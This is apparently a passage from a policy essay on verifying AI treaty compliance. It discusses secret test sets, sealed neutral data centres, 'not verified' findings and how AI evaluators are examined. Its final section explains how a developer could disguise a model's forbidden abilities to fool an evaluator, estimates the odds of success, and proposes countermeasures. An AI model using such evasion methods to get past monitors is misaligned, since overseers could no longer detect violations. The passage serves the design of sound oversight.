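Harack and colleagues recommend keeping test content secret, because developers can "teach to the test" once it is public, while building the surrounding infrastructure in the open, where outsiders can look for faults. The inspectorate could publish how it writes and scores test cases, but run them only inside a sealed data centre that releases nothing but the scores. Before each round, it could publish a hash of the whole set. Nobody could read the cases from the hash, but the inspectorate could later use it to prove that it had not swapped them to make a particular evaluator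 fail.

Harack and colleagues also advise states to keep some of their own tests secret from all other states. That is sensible for a government's private assessment, but it cannot settle a dispute about the floor. China would not accept that its evaluator had failed an American test that nobody else had seen. After each round, the inspectorate could show both sides a small random sample of the shared cases so they could confirm that the violations were real. It would then have to retire those cases. It should also replace the rest gradually and watch for evaluators that do much better on old cases than on new ones of similar difficulty.

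### When too few evaluators remain

A party might refuse to let the original evaluator continue, even though the rules had suspended its objection. The inspectorate cannot force its way into a data centre, but it can decline to certify what it could not check, and the agreement could make that automatic. If a party's objections left no evaluator or team above the floor, and no substitute passed within 30 days, the inspectorate would record the inspection as "not verified".

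The IAEA's clause on repeated refusals depends on a Director General willing to refer the matter and a Board willing to act. An automatic finding requires neither, and it does not accuse anyone of cheating. Baker and colleagues mention the harsher options of presuming that an uncooperative party has broken the rules or defining its lack of cooperation as a procedural violation. Presuming guilt from an objection would go too far, because honest governments will also object to a rival's models.

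The label needs a consequence, or a violator will simply accept it. When the evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues list steps of increasing severity, from requests for clarification and focused investigations to more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of computing clusters and partial penalties. For an untested model, the natural consequence is a ban on deployment until the inspection is complete, so that delay would hurt the party that caused it. This would work less well when the suspected violation is a secret training run, because a government that denies the run exists can hardly lose permission to use its result. Pausing the site's computers would then be more effective, but much harder to enforce.

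The requesting party could abuse an automatic "not verified" finding. Under a rule like Article X, which requires both parties' approval, it could reject every evaluator itself and so obtain the finding against its rival. Only the inspected party's objections should count towards the finding, and the inspectorate should have to offer evaluators from at least two origins before recording it.

If most major powers collected such findings, the label would lose its force, just as routine vetoes would make a refusal less informative. Because the outcome would depend on a number, governments would also pressure whoever measured it. Still, a dispute about whether a substitute scored 71 or 73 per cent is easier to resolve than one about whether refusals "impede" inspections, as long as the parties agree on the number of cases and the method before the test.

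### Examination instead of a veto

The inspected party will be more willing to accept these limits if it can protect itself in other ways. It could examine the evaluator beforehand, run it in a data centre that both sides have checked, and restrict what the evaluator can report.

Harack and colleagues would use the chips' protected mode described earlier, with both sides reviewing the code before it ran. The inspected party has good reason to review it closely, because a test can be used for spying. Their example is a hidden test of whether a state's AI model recognises a certain camouflage pattern, which could expose a weakness in that state's military. To check for this, the parties could replace part of a secret test with an openly developed equivalent. If the test then behaved very differently from its declared purpose, they would know something was wrong.

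An evaluator's weights are harder to examine than ordinary code, and they are valuable to the company that made them. The inspected party's experts should therefore study them inside the sealed data centre, under the same restrictions that protect the target model. They could bring in their own tools, but could take out only their decision to accept the evaluator or object to it.

The data centre would be in a neutral state or under an international institution. Both sides would inspect the hardware and watch the building, and in normal operation nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Each might also reserve the right to wipe or destroy every data storage device if someone attacked the site. Baker and colleagues propose a similar but smaller facility called a "trusted cluster". The inspected party would control the cluster's outside communications, block cables and radio signals,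 and search staff for storage devices as they left.

Nobody has yet built such a facility to the necessary standard. Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, but they acknowledge security problems with no publicly known robust solution. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". In a more modest precedent, the UK's AI Security Institute used existing chip features to pilot confidential evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. But Anthropic and the British government are not adversaries, and Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions of these features.

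The parties could limit the output to a single bit per judgement, compliant or not. Harack and colleagues suggest this for human assessors working inside the facility, and mention that a flag visible from outside could transmit the bit. If each of Article X's 20 yearly inspections released one bit, a state would give away 20 bits a year, too little to reveal any technical secret. But "not compliant" alone would convince nobody, so the parties would need to agree in advance that such a result entitles human assessors from a neutral state to read the relevant transcripts. These assessors would remember what they read, so Harack and colleagues consider later restrictions on them, such as a ban on working for governments or leading AI companies for several years.

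In this scheme the inspected party can still refuse any individual test after reading its code, and it can stop the data centre by withholding its agreement. It could use either power as another veto. Harack and colleagues expect that other states might treat the refusal of a perfectly reasonable test as a sign of non-compliance, which would discourage some abuse. A safer rule would count every refused test as one of the party's free objections, and record the inspection as "not verified" if the remaining tests fell below the competence floor.

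### Preparing for a known evaluator

A party that can study an evaluator can learn to deceive it. Harack and colleagues recognise this problem, as do Baker and colleagues, who note that showing the inspected party more of the tests would make those tests easier to cheat.

The danger is greatest if the party can practise. Suppose an evaluator misses 20 per cent of violations, and a developer tries ten different disguises for a forbidden ability. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one disguise works is

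1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

The developer would then use that disguise in the real inspection. With a copy of the evaluator on its own computers, it could try millions of disguises. The developer should therefore never receive a copy, and during the examination it should not be able to run its own models or transcripts past the evaluator and see the results. If it wants to check for bias against its models, it can give its material to the inspectorate, which would report only an overall rate of false alarms.

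A rule could also require the developer to submit a hash of its target model before its government's experts see the evaluator, so that it cannot adapt the model to what they learn. Harack and colleagues propose the same sequence for checking secret tests, where one side must commit itself before the other reveals how it will check. The rule would protect the current inspection but not the next one, because the experts will remember what they saw. The inspectorate can make their knowledge less useful by having the evaluator write new tasks and by choosing it at random from several approved ones, so that a violator would have to prepare for all of them.

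Letting the inspected party examine an evaluator unavoidably makes the evaluator somewhat worse at finding violations, but the inspectorate can measure the loss. It could give a team of its own experts the same access that the inspected party gets, ask them to hide violations, and record the percentage that the evaluator still finds. If that figure falls from 80 to 74 per cent, examination has reduced detection much less than a veto that would leave an evaluator scoring 60 per cent. If it falls to 55 per cent, the inspected party is learning too much, and the inspectorate should shorten the examination or show less of the model.
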